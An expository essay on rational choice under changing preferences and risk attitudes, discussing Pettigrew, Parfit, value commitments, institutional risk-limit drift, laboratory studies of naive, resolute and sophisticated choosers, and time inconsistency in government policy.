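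Her doctors also need to know why she refused treatment. If she refused because she expected to be miserable, and she is not, treating her may be consistent with her earlier values, since she was wrong only about how she would feel. If she expected to be content but refused because she thought such a life beneath her dignity, her earlier values do conflict with her present wishes.

### Letting the present preference rule

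The simplest answer is that an agent should act on the preferences he has when he chooses. The young heir is then right to sign the document, and the older heir is right to ask his wife to revoke it, but this doesn't help her decide which of them to obey.

A more serious problem is that a choice may take effect after the preference behind it has gone. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but will probably not enjoy it at ninety. If his present taste for fast rides settles the matter, he should pay, even though he will probably have lost that taste by the time he takes the trip.

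A defender can reply that Erik only wants to go on rides while he enjoys them. Many desires, but not all, are conditional in this way. Pettigrew quotes Parfit's remark that as a young man he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want to be one later. The heir's wish for the peasants to have the land is also unconditional, so the fact that he will stop caring about it is no reason for him to drop it now.

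Letting only the future preference count would go too far in the other direction, and Pettigrew rejects this rule because it gives too little weight to present values. Another of his characters, Fernando, can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now but expects that at retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If only his future values count, he should not sign, however much he cares about the charities today.

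### Lasting and endorsed preferences

Another answer is to count the preference that lasts longest, or the one the person will endorse when he looks back. This explains why the television viewer should stop after one episode. But it may also support the heir's later preference, since he could hold his new views for forty years and never regret keeping the land. Under Gauthier's condition, too, he need not keep to the document if he would rather never have signed it.

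The main objection to favouring the more lasting preference is that a preference does not become more reasonable by becoming permanent. On that view, the potential addict's earlier preference counts if his craving will fade, but not if the drug has changed him for good. His craving would therefore count for more if the drug did more damage to his judgement.

A choice can also produce the approval that later seems to justify it. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others. A nudge can be judged legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that if the nudge changed her values, she may approve only because of that change.

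In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child and will not wish she had had a different one. She might reason that she may as well conceive now, since she will be glad she did. Pettigrew rejects this reasoning because Deborah would be equally glad of the other child if she waited. Her later feelings are the same either way, so her present preference for the healthy child should decide.

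He also argues that looking back leads people to compare the wrong things. Suppose one pill makes you love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more, while another makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. Whichever you choose, you will afterwards prefer ice cream to sorbet. But you should clearly choose the first pill and the sorbet, because you will love what you eat.

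Perhaps the preference that should count is the one the person wants to have. Giang, for example, values seriousness but would like to value it a little less and be more frivolous. Pettigrew objects that letting such higher-order wishes decide would give them a veto over everything else a person values. They also wouldn't settle the heir's case, since in youth and in middle age alike, he may be content with the values he has at the time.

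### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides for all of them. It relies on its own beliefs about the world, but it evaluates each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that all the selves would give it.

Aneri, for example, has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. By her present values, police work is worth 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her job will then be worth 10 to her. If she chooses conservation, her values will not change. Suppose that she ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α, and gives her future self the remaining 1 − α. Police work is then worth

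3α + 10(1 − α)

and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation assumes that the 3 and the 10 are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares averaging utilities on different scales to averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. The result can also depend on how much detail Aneri includes when describing the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child is worth 2 if the description leaves out whether the child is an introvert, and 0 if it includes this. Not adopting is worth 1 either way, so the extra detail reverses the choice. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the person's selves will ever care about.

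Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few limits on how much weight people give their different selves. Following Parfit, he suggests that they give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by similar values, or by sacrifices that one has made and the other benefits from. He does not require equal weights, because they could leave people feeling alienated from their own decisions.

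Parfit (1984) gives a different reason to doubt that all times must count equally. A patient wakes up in hospital and does not know whether he had ten hours of agony yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope that they had already had the ten hours, although their lives would then contain more pain. Anyone who insists on complete neutrality between times must call this hope irrational.

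But with unequal weights, the original conflict can return. Suppose that the heir's two selves value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the young heir | Value to the older heir |
|---|---|---|
| The peasants get the land | 10 | 2 |
| The heir keeps the land | 0 | 8 |

If each self gives three quarters of the weight to his own values, the young heir scores giving the land away at 8 and keeping it at 2, while the older heir scores giving it away at 4 and keeping it at 6. They disagree even though both have weighed the two selves as Pettigrew recommends. With equal weights, both would score giving it away at 6 and keeping it at 4.

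The most serious objection to settling disputes between selves by weighing them is that the weights may change. If they depend on closeness to the present self, they shift as the person ages, and he may again abandon a plan without learning anything new. Pettigrew accepts that such a person may be open to exploitation, but denies that this makes him irrational. The method can still help each self decide, but it doesn't settle which one the wife should obey.

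Pettigrew also discusses whether past values should count at all. In one example, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and takes pride in facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that people should ignore their past values, which seems to imply that Bill should call for the priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values have not changed, and that despite his fear he still values facing death without religion.

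### Value commitments

To say this about Bill, we have to distinguish what a person wants at the moment from what he is committed to. This distinction is central to DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*. He describes Joe, who cares about his health and can afford either a piece of fruit or a slice of cake. Joe has a value commitment to his health if he believes he has good reasons to pursue it, feels positively about it, and keeps this attitude in different settings. DesRoches argues that Joe should resolutely follow a plan based on this commitment.

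Joe can still eat cake sometimes. His plan may allow for a few unhealthy choices, or he may reflect again and give up the commitment. He may also depart from the plan when a craving is strong enough, provided he would be willing to act on every equally strong craving. An ordinary craving fails this test because Joe would rather always have fruit than always have cake, which is the same reason Gauthier gave about temptation.

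The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that anyone can identify Joe's true preference. Joe values his waistline, but he also values small pleasures and spontaneity. He gives more weight to these pleasures and spontaneity in front of the cake, and more to his waistline in front of a mirror. The economists see no scientific basis for treating his preference at the mirror as the true one. DesRoches replies that value commitments are psychologically real and remain fairly stable across settings.

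That reply may be good enough for Joe, but it does not help with the heir. DesRoches thinks it would be a weakness in resolute choice if it required Joe to keep his plan after sincerely giving up the commitment behind it. By the same reasoning, the older heir may abandon his plan if he has thought carefully and no longer believes in socialism. The young man and the older man each identify with their own ideals, so identification cannot decide between them. A person facing temptation may also convince himself that he has reflected and changed his values when he has only found an excuse.

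The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whose view Verbeek discusses, compares an earlier decision to a doctor's advice. It is reasonable to follow a doctor who is better placed to judge, but not if new information casts doubt on her judgement. Likewise, an earlier decision has authority only if the earlier self was better placed to judge. This view supports the television viewer's plan. In the heir's case, it is less clear who was better placed, since the young man had less experience of life but the older man profits from changing his mind.

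The earlier preference therefore has the strongest claim to count when the later self still holds the values behind the plan but is poorly placed to apply them. If he has given up those values after careful thought, having once held them gives him little reason to follow the plan. The peasants or his wife may still have claims on him, but those do not depend on which preference came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone may change so much that he has no lasting concerns, in which case inconsistent choices may be inevitable.

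### Three reasons for accepting more risk

An agent's risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given harm that it accepts for a given benefit. Pettigrew lists sensitivity to risk among the questions his account of changing selves does not yet cover. When an agent accepts a risk that it used to refuse, we should first find out whether its tolerance has changed.

Suppose that a hospital is considering a new operation for chronic pain. Its board counts a death as about a hundred times as bad as relief from the pain is good, so it accepts a risk of death of up to about 1%. It estimates the actual risk at 2% and refuses to operate. A year later it approves the operation, which could happen for any of three reasons:

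| Reason | Estimated risk | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A study finds that the operation is safer than the board thought | 0.5% | 1% |
| The pain gets three times worse because a painkiller is no longer available | 2% | 3% |
| The board gets used to the risk, or the hospital comes to depend on the income | 2% | 3% |

After the study, the board is still applying its old standard to new facts. Its earlier members would also have approved the operation if they had seen the results. If they planned to operate once the risk fell below 1%, the board is carrying out their plan.

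In the other two cases, the board has raised the limit itself. When the painkiller runs out, the board has a reason that its earlier members could accept. Relief is now worth three times as much and a death is as bad as before, so the same comparison of harms and benefits supports a limit of 3%. The earlier members might have written this into the plan by setting a higher limit for more severe pain. But if the board has only become used to the risk, or wants the income, they would have no such reason to raise the limit.

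The last two rows of the table contain the same numbers, so an outsider who sees only the new limit cannot tell whether the stakes have changed or the standard has drifted. This applies both to a hospital's limit and to one in an AI developer's revised safety policy. The outsider needs to know what became more valuable or less harmful, and whether this would have persuaded the people who set the old limit.

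Drift is also hard for an agent to notice in itself. If the board raises its limit by a tenth at each review, starting from 1%, the limit will pass 3% at the twelfth review, although no single increase looks important. Quinn's self-torturer gets into trouble through similarly small steps. The board can ask whether it would have approved a move from 1% to 3% in a single decision. To check for the influence of money, it can ask whether it would accept the same risk for an operation that earned the hospital nothing.

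If we go by the present preference, a drifted limit is as good as any other. If we go by the preference that lasts, the drifted limit may count simply because it has persisted. But if we go by value commitments, we have a reason to restore the old limit, because the board never gave up its commitment on reflection. A board is more like the older heir if it reconsiders how bad chronic pain is and concludes, without learning anything new, that it has undervalued relief. To an outsider this may look the same as drift, especially if the hospital also profits.

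Evidence and standards can also change at the same time. Suppose the estimated risk of an operation falls from 2% to 1.4% while the limit rises from 1% to 1.5%. The board can truthfully announce that a study has lowered the estimated risk and that the operation is now acceptable, but it would still refuse the operation under the old limit. Comparing the new estimate with the old limit shows whether the new evidence alone is enough to justify approval.

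### When an expected change of belief is coherent

Beliefs about risk must meet a condition that preferences need not. If someone's present estimate is unbiased and he expects to learn properly from evidence, he cannot expect the estimate to fall on average. He may think it will probably fall, but the possible rises must balance the possible falls.

Suppose that the board thinks there is an 80% chance that the operation carries a 0.5% risk of death and a 20% chance that it carries an 8% risk. Its present estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

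(0.8 × 0.5%) + (0.2 × 8%) = 0.4% + 1.6% = 2%

Suppose a trial will reveal whether the true figure is 0.5% or 8%. The board's estimate has an 80% chance of falling to 0.5%, which is coherent only because it also has a 20% chance of rising to 8%, so that the weighted average equals the current estimate of 2%. The board can therefore say that it will probably approve next year what it forbids today, without expecting its standard to change.

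Suppose instead that the board sees an 80% chance that the estimate will fall to 0.5% and a 20% chance that it will stay at 2%. The expected later estimate is then 0.8%. If the board trusts the trial, it should already put the risk at 0.8%, which is low enough to operate today. If it still believes that the risk is 2%, it must expect the trial or its own later judgement to be biased. An auditor can point this out without knowing how dangerous the operation is.

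The Reflection Principle requires a present belief to match the expected later one. In Pettigrew's example, a woman thinks there is a 1/4 chance that a child is an introvert. She thinks there is a 1/3 chance that this estimate will rise to 3/4 and a 2/3 chance that it will fall to 0, so her expected later estimate is also 1/4. The principle follows if she will update her beliefs on her total evidence in the standard way. It does not apply if she expects to forget something important or reason badly.

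The test can't be used to judge a change in the limit. The board can coherently expect to accept a 3% risk next year, because a limit is not an estimate of a fact and so can't be biased or unbiased. Philosophers who believe that one set of values is correct for everyone could treat preferences as estimates of those values and apply a similar test, but Pettigrew finds this kind of objectivism implausibly strong.

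A board can also pass the test and still be badly wrong. If it believes both before and after the trial that the risk is 2%, but the true risk is 6%, its beliefs are coherent but mistaken. A single fall in the estimate doesn't show bias either, since the board gave a fall an 80% chance. A long run of falls is more suspicious. If ten independent estimates each had an 80% chance of falling, all ten would fall only about 11% of the time, and all of twenty only about 1% of the time.

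The board's interests can also influence which trial it runs. Suppose the board wants permission to operate and chooses a less sensitive trial, which never raises a false alarm but misses a dangerous operation two times in seven. The operation then has an 86% chance of passing instead of 80%. The correct estimate is exactly 1% after a pass, just within the limit, and 8% after a failure. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates still average 2%, so the board's forecast is coherent even though it chose the trial more likely to give the result it wanted.

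An earlier board may have the opposite motive if it distrusts its successors. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) studies a researcher who decides what to investigate while someone else acts on the results. The researcher may choose not to investigate at all if he expects the other person to react far too strongly to any news.

For example, suppose the present board would like to add 10 operations a month for each percentage point the estimated risk falls, but expects the next board to add 25. If the trial lowers the estimate by one point, the next board will add 15 more operations a month than the present board would like. Without the trial, the monthly total would be only 10 below the present board's ideal, so the present board may prefer that nobody learns the risk is lower. Benkert and colleagues extend the model to one person whose preferences change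 and find that naivety can be an advantage.

### Records without accidents

A period without accidents is evidence of safety, but it can mislead anyone who looks only at the places that had no accidents. Suppose a hundred hospitals each try a different new operation on twenty patients. Each operation has an 80% chance of carrying a 0.5% risk of death and a 20% chance of carrying an 8% risk, so each hospital initially estimates the risk of death at 2%.

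| Result after twenty operations | Hospitals, on average | New estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 76 | 0.87% |
| At least one death | 24 | 5.6% |

The average over all hundred hospitals is still 2%. But if the hospitals where someone died stop operating, a reviewer who visits only the others will find that every estimate has fallen by more than half. He may wrongly accuse the hospitals of bias, or he may conclude that new operations generally turn out safer than expected and advise the next hospital to count on a similar fall.

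The same problem arises within a single institution if a death would end the programme. Its board reviews the limit only after a period without deaths, so it never sees the cases where the estimate would have risen. The board is still right to lower its estimate to 0.87%. On average, however, about four of the seventy-six hospitals without deaths have an operation with an 8% risk and have been lucky.

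A board may also be tempted to count a good record twice. The operation's risk, at 0.87%, is already within the old limit of 1%, so the board can approve it without changing its standard. If the board also raises the limit to 3% because nobody has died, it can approve a different operation with a 2.5% risk, even though the twenty successful operations are not evidence of how much risk is worth taking.

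## What people do when their risk preferences shift

Most of the evidence on how people respond to a foreseeable change in their attitude to risk comes from laboratory experiments. Economists have tried to infer people's plans from their choices and from what they will pay to face a decision, rather than use the simpler method of asking for the plans and then watching what people do. Hey and Lotito (2007) point out in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* that subjects have no incentive to report their plans honestly unless the experimenter enforces them, and enforcing a plan makes it a binding commitment. Asking may also prompt people to plan when they otherwise would not.

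### Choices and bids

Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees, in three sets of four. The trees used the same kind of reversal as McClennen's lottery. In one set, the first tree offered an immediate choice between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £50. The second gave the subject a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. The third added an alternative at the start, which paid £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. The fourth offered a single choice among all three prospects.

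Suppose that, like McClennen's gambler, he plans at the start to gamble on the £50 but would take the certain £30 if he got the choice. His type then determines what he does in the third tree and how much he will pay to play it.

| Kind of choice | What he thinks the tree is worth | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A 20% chance of £50 | Enters the lottery | Takes the £30 |
| Resolute | A 20% chance of £50 | Enters the lottery | Gambles |
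| Sophisticated | A 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1 | Takes the extra pound | Never gets there |

The naive subject pays too much because he expects to gamble and then doesn't. He bids the same amount as the resolute subject, so only his second move distinguishes them. The sophisticated subject bids less than either.

Hey and Lotito auctioned the trees to groups of five subjects to collect honest bids. Subjects had 15 minutes with each set of trees to practise and bid, and then played all twelve trees. One of the five then drew a tree at random, and the highest bidder for it paid the second-highest bid and received their winnings from that tree. Everyone also received a £20 fee. In the final round, Hey and Lotito fixed the chance events so that they could observe the later choices, which they admit was a deception.

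A single choice is weak evidence of someone's type, because people asked the same question twice give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore fitted a model of each type to all of a subject's 12 choices and 12 bids, allowing for random error and distorted probabilities. They assigned each subject to the type that fitted best, classing 25 as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated.

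The labels don't apply to people who maximise expected utility, because they have no preference reversal to deal with. Only 28 of the 50 subjects clearly departed from expected utility, and of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. The other four subjects classed as sophisticated may therefore have had no reversal to anticipate. Hey and Lotito tried two versions of the sophisticated model and used whichever fitted better, so the low count isn't due to a narrow definition. They note that economists' models of saving mostly assume sophisticated consumers, but their results make it doubtful that this assumption describes real people.

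The counts conceal large differences in certainty. If the three types are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a subject belongs to a given type is

exp(L) / [exp(L naive) + exp(L resolute) + exp(L sophisticated)]

where L is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well that type's model fits the subject's data. For one subject, this gives 63% for naive, 31% for sophisticated and 6% for resolute. Another subject, whom Hey and Lotito also class as naive, has log-likelihoods of −0.50 for naive, −0.55 for resolute and −0.54 for sophisticated. The formula then gives 34%, 33% and 33%, so his data say almost nothing about his type.

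### Dividing the money twice

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, replaced the trees with a simpler task. In Rome, 71 subjects each worked through 27 problems. In each problem, the subject divided €40 between Left and Right. The computer then chose a side at random, with chances the subject knew, and the subject lost whatever they had put on the other side. They divided the remaining money between Left and Right, the computer chose again at random, and they kept what they had put on the chosen side. At the end, each subject received the money they had kept in one of the 27 problems.

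They also added a fourth type, the "myopic" subject, who makes his first division as if he will be paid straight after it. Older work used "myopic" for naive choice, but a naive subject plans for both stages and later changes the plan.

In one of the problems, Left has a 60% chance at the first stage. It has an 80% chance at the second stage if Left came up first, and a 60% chance if Right did. Hey and Panaccione calculated what each type would do if he gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones:

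| Kind of choice | Euros on Left at first | Euros on Left again, if Left comes up | Share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 28.88 | 19.93 | 69% |
| Resolute | 28.88 | 23.32 | 81% |
| Sophisticated | 24.69 | 17.04 | 69% |
| Myopic | 20.00 | 13.80 | 69% |

These amounts come from a weighting function that turns a probability p into

w(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

With g equal to 1, the weights are the true probabilities and the person maximises expected utility. The table uses a g of 0.6. At the start, getting Left twice has a probability of 48% and a weight of 0.41. The best plan pays the same in the other three cases, so they split the remaining weight equally, at about 0.20 each. Getting Left twice therefore counts about twice as much as getting Left and then Right. But once Left has come up, a second Left has a weight of 0.60 and a Right has 0.40, so the second Left counts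 only one and a half times as much. The subject now wants to spread his money more evenly than he planned.

Only the resolute subject still divides the money by the weights he used at the start. The other three divide what remains in the same proportions as one another, so only their first division distinguishes them.

The myopic subject could make his mistake even if his preferences never changed. Someone who maximised expected utility with the same attitude to money would put €29.85 on Left at first, but only €27.69 if he ignored the second stage.

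The resolute model fitted more subjects than the other three combined:

| Kind of choice | Best fit | Best fit, significant at 5% | Best fit, significant at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 39 | 22 | 17 |
| Sophisticated | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Naive | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Myopic | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| No clear type | – | 35 | 49 |

Nearly half the subjects had no clear type at the 5% level, but most of those who did were resolute. Among the 35 subjects who clearly departed from expected utility, the best-fitting type was resolute for 24, sophisticated for 7, naive for 2 and myopic for 2.

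Hey and Panaccione tested their method on simulated subjects whose type they knew. It correctly classified all the resolute and naive subjects and 97% of the sophisticated ones. But it classified 17% of the myopic subjects as naive and 12% as resolute, so a few of the 39 may really be myopic. The simulated subjects distorted probabilities moderately and chose fairly precisely. The method will make more mistakes with subjects who choose carelessly or whose preferences are close to expected utility.

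### Why the two studies disagree

Half the subjects were naive in the earlier study, but only about one in eight in the later one. Hey and Panaccione were surprised to find so many resolute subjects and considered whether their software might have encouraged resolute choice by showing all the chances on the opening screen. But the screen did not show the overall chance of each final outcome, and subjects never had to state a plan for the second stage. Inertia cannot explain the result either, because the slider started at a random position at each stage, so subjects could not keep to a plan by leaving it alone.

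The later study also had better data. In Hey and Lotito's experiment, all the types behave alike in two of the four trees in each set, so only 12 of the 24 observations are direct evidence of a subject's type. Hey and Panaccione had 54 observations per subject, each an amount in euros. A resolute subject who misjudges the right division by a euro or two still looks resolute, whereas in the earlier experiment a resolute subject who presses the wrong button at the second node of a tree looks exactly like a naive one.

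The auction may also have biased the results. A sophisticated subject should bid less than the others in some of the trees, so if he gets carried away and overbids, he will look naive or resolute. This could help explain why Hey and Lotito found so few sophisticated subjects, but not why they found so many naive ones.

Hey and Lotito were surprised to find 20 resolute subjects, and suggested that 15 minutes of practice had given people time to work out a strategy and see the advantage of keeping to it. Hey and Panaccione found an even larger share of resolute subjects without a practice period, so practice is unlikely to be the main cause. The studies also used students from different countries, and the later one added a fourth type to the classification, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed. The later study provides better evidence about behaviour in its own task,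 but it doesn't show that people are resolute in general.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the exact odds. Economists call this "ambiguity", and two experiments have looked for the same types under ambiguity.

Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, adapted the task of dividing money twice. Instead of stating the chances, they showed subjects a frame of squares that kept switching between two colours. The share of squares in each colour stayed constant and equalled the probability of the corresponding side, but subjects had to estimate it by eye. The experimenters gave 35 problems to 116 economics students in Bari, half of whom played for money. They classified the students as follows:

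| Kind of choice | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 33 | 39 |
| Resolute | 21 | 14 |
| Myopic | 3 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 0 |

The table has no row for naive subjects because the experimenters did not fit a separate naive model. They describe the myopic person as someone who always chooses what looks best at the moment, which sounds like naive choice, but they model her as someone who treats each stage as her last. The experiment therefore cannot show how many people make a plan for both stages and then abandon it.

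The count of one sophisticated subject is also misleading. The criterion for choosing between models penalises extra parameters, and the sophisticated model has two more than expected utility. For one paid subject, the sophisticated model fitted slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −304.80 against −304.94 for expected utility, but the subject was classified as expected utility because of the penalty. Many other cases were similarly close. In this study, both sophisticated and expected-utility types reason backwards from the last choice, so the low count does not mean that people failed to look ahead.

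The resolute figures are even less reliable. With almost no ambiguity, the resolute model makes nearly the same predictions as expected utility, so it should be able to fit any subject nearly as well. Yet for one subject its log-likelihood is −420, compared with −153 for expected utility. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* also lists identical fitted resolute parameters for 18 of the 58 paid subjects. Most likely, the computer's search for the best parameters stopped at its starting values. If so, the resolute model was not properly fitted to those subjects, and the study may have classed some of them wrongly.

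Caferra and colleagues think that payment makes people take ambiguity more seriously, because paid subjects were more often resolute and less often followed expected utility. They report a significant difference between the groups. But 21 of 58 paid subjects were resolute, compared with 14 of 58 unpaid subjects, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

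Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, came to the opposite conclusion about which type is common. A transparent machine kept 4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow balls in constant motion, so that subjects could see all three colours but could hardly count the balls. The 58 subjects each answered 60 questions. In each question, they divided tokens among the colours, then learned one colour that had not come up. They lost their tokens on that colour and could move the rest between the other two. A token's value depended on the colour it was placed on, and the values changed from question to question.

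Only about half of these subjects behaved as expected utility theory predicts. Most of the others were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute.

Moving tokens in this task does not by itself show that a subject is naive, because sophisticated subjects may move them too. A sophisticated subject knows that he can divide the tokens again later, so at first he cares most about how much he will have left after losing each colour. Georgalos works out an example in which the naive and sophisticated subjects both move tokens at the second stage, but in opposite directions. If they dislike ambiguity, the naive subject moves tokens towards an equal payment from the two remaining colours, while the sophisticated subject moves them towards the colour he thinks more likely. The resolute subject leaves his tokens where they are.

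Georgalos also reports extensive violations of dynamic consistency, but he uses the term differently from Caferra and colleagues. He applies it to preferences, so a sophisticated subject whose ranking changes between the stages counts as inconsistent. Caferra and colleagues count the same subject as consistent because he carries out the plan he made. The people Georgalos counts as inconsistent therefore include some who never abandoned a plan.

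Among people who depart from expected utility under ambiguity, one experiment found 35 resolute subjects and 1 sophisticated one, counting paid and unpaid students together, while the other found mostly sophisticated subjects. The tasks differed, and weaknesses in the fitting by Caferra and colleagues make their result less reliable than the other. But Georgalos also had to assume a particular model of how people form and revise their beliefs, and his classification of subjects depends on that model. Until one group of subjects has tried both tasks, neither result can be treated as an estimate of how common each type is in the population.

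### Planning to stop after a loss

Gamblers and investors often decide in advance how much they are willing to lose, then exceed that limit. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2025), Rawley Heimer, Zwetelina Iliewa, Alex Imas and Martin Weber studied this pattern in brokerage records and experiments. People planned to stop after losing, but then chased their losses by taking further risks.

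A constructed example shows how a person with fixed tastes can do this. He may make up to three bets, each with an equal chance of winning or losing £10, and he judges every result by his total gain or loss since he began. A loss hurts him one and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases him. He distorts probabilities as in Hey and Panaccione's table, giving a chance of 1/2 a weight of 0.42, 1/4 a weight of 0.29 and 1/8 a weight of 0.21.

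He would refuse a single bet, which he values at 4.2 − 6.3, or −2.1. But he likes the plan of betting until he first loses. Under this plan he has a 1/8 chance of winning £30, a 1/8 chance of winning £10, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/2 chance of losing £10. He values the gains at

(0.21 × 30) + (0.29 − 0.21) × 10 = 7.1

and the loss at 6.3, so the plan is worth 0.8 to him and he starts to bet.

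Suppose that he loses the first bet. If he stops, he has lost £10 for certain, which he values at −15. If he bets once more and then stops, he will either break even or be £20 down, which he values at about −12.5. He therefore carries on, although nothing has happened that his plan did not cover. If he wins the first bet instead, he finds that keeping the £10 is now worth slightly more to him than continuing as planned, so he stops. If he is naive, his results are the mirror image of his plan:

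| Total result | Chance under his plan | Chance under what he does |
|---|---|---|
| Wins £30 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Wins £10 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Breaks even | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Loses £10 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Loses £30 | 0 | 1/8 |

These results are worth about −6.5 to him when judged at the start. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee them and refuse to bet, while a resolute one would bet and stop at the first loss.

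Suppose a broker offers a contract that binds the customer to keep betting after a win and stop at the first loss. The sophisticated person will then accept the risk he would otherwise refuse, because he can count on carrying out the plan, which is worth 0.8 to him. Offering commitment can therefore lead more people to take a risk while limiting what each of them can lose. A stop order that only limits losses would not persuade the sophisticated person, since he knows he would also stop after a first win, which leaves him with the single bet he values at −2.1. The naive person sees no need for binding and starts betting with or without the contract. A contract he could cancel would not help him, because he would cancel it after the first bet, whether he won or lost.

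Unlike the classifications from York, Rome and Bari, evidence about chasing losses compares what people planned with what they did, so departures from the plan are visible without fitting a model of preferences. But it does not show why people departed from their plans. An investor who carries on after a loss may have learned something about the company since he made his plan. An experiment with known odds can exclude this, but a subject who chases a loss may still be either a naive one who did not foresee doing so or one who resolved to stop and failed. Brokerage records also leave out anyone who foresaw that he would chase his losses and so never opened an account, which means they tend to understate how many people are sophisticated.

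### How little the plans cost to keep

The large number of resolute subjects in Rome is less surprising given how little it cost them to keep to their plans. In one problem, the resolute subject has €28.88 left and had planned to put €23.32 on Left, but would now rather put only €19.93 there. By his current preferences, the division he would like is worth as much to him as a certain €15.00, and the one he planned is worth €14.73. Keeping to the plan costs him about 28 cents, and since Hey and Panaccione paid for only one problem in 27, the expected cost is about one cent. In Jaffray's urn example, by comparison, cooperating with an earlier self cost about $11 out of a possible $100.

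Such a small cost also makes the types hard to identify. A subject who loses a cent by choosing the wrong division for his type has little reason to work out the right one, and may follow a rule of thumb instead. Psychologists have observed people dividing money in proportion to the probabilities. Hey and Panaccione point out that this rule gives the same division as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function for money.

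Some subjects classed as resolute may not have used any resolve. A person who treats the two stages as one problem with four possible results will make the resolute divisions without noticing that he could prefer something else. Georgalos acknowledges the same difficulty in his own task, where a subject who commits himself to his first allocation behaves exactly like one who revises his beliefs in a way that keeps his preferences consistent. McClennen's account can be read in the same two ways, and choices alone cannot show which reading is true of a given person.

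The time between plan and action was also short. Hey and Panaccione's subjects made their second division soon after the first, with the chances still on the screen and no craving or outside pressure to change their minds. Someone who keeps a plan in those conditions may still abandon one after several years, when they have forgotten some of their reasons and have much more to gain from dropping it. A saver or a recovering addict also has to keep the same plan many times, whereas the subjects began a new problem every few minutes.

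Hey and Panaccione suggest that if most people are resolute, governments may have less need to intervene in decisions such as saving for a pension. They add that this holds only if the earlier preferences are the true ones, which their experiment cannot establish. The suggestion also assumes that people are as resolute about pensions as they were about dividing €40 in the experiment.

The subjects in all these laboratory studies were students who decided alone and carried out their own plans. In an organisation, the people who have to keep to a plan often did not make it, and they may have to persuade colleagues who would gain from abandoning it.

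## Whether an institution can be resolute

### What carries over from a person

The definitions of naive, sophisticated and resolute choice do not require the agent to be a single person, so they can also apply to a hospital board or a government. Other parts of the theory apply less well to institutions. Bratman used regret to decide which plans deserve keeping, but directors who relax a safety limit may have left by the time anyone is harmed, and their successors have no decision of their own to regret. Institutions also do not have cravings. An institution's preference at a given time is whatever its decision procedure produces from the preferences of the people taking part, such as the option that wins a vote. The result can change because new members or owners arrive, or because the existing ones face new incentives. It can also change when the same people take part and their preferences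 stay the same.

### A government that gains by breaking its word

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how a government can reverse itself although everyone agrees on a single, fixed objective. In their main example the government controls inflation, and unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

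The natural rate is the unemployment rate when people forecast inflation correctly, and lambda (λ) measures how strongly surprise inflation affects jobs. One explanation is that workers and firms agree wages in advance, so if prices rise faster than they expected, labour turns out cheap and firms hire more.

Suppose that the natural rate is 6%, that λ is 1, and that everyone would ideally like zero inflation and 4% unemployment. They all measure how bad a year is by

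loss = inflation² + (unemployment − 4)²

The government announces zero inflation. If people believe the announcement and the government keeps its word, unemployment is 6% and the loss is 4. But once people have fixed their wages, 1% inflation would lower unemployment to 5% and cut the loss to 2.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trust the government, and it keeps its word | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4 |
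| People trust the government, and it breaks its word | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2 |
| People expect the government to do what suits it | 2% | 2% | 6% | 8 |
| People distrust the government, but it keeps its word | 2% | 0% | 8% | 16 |

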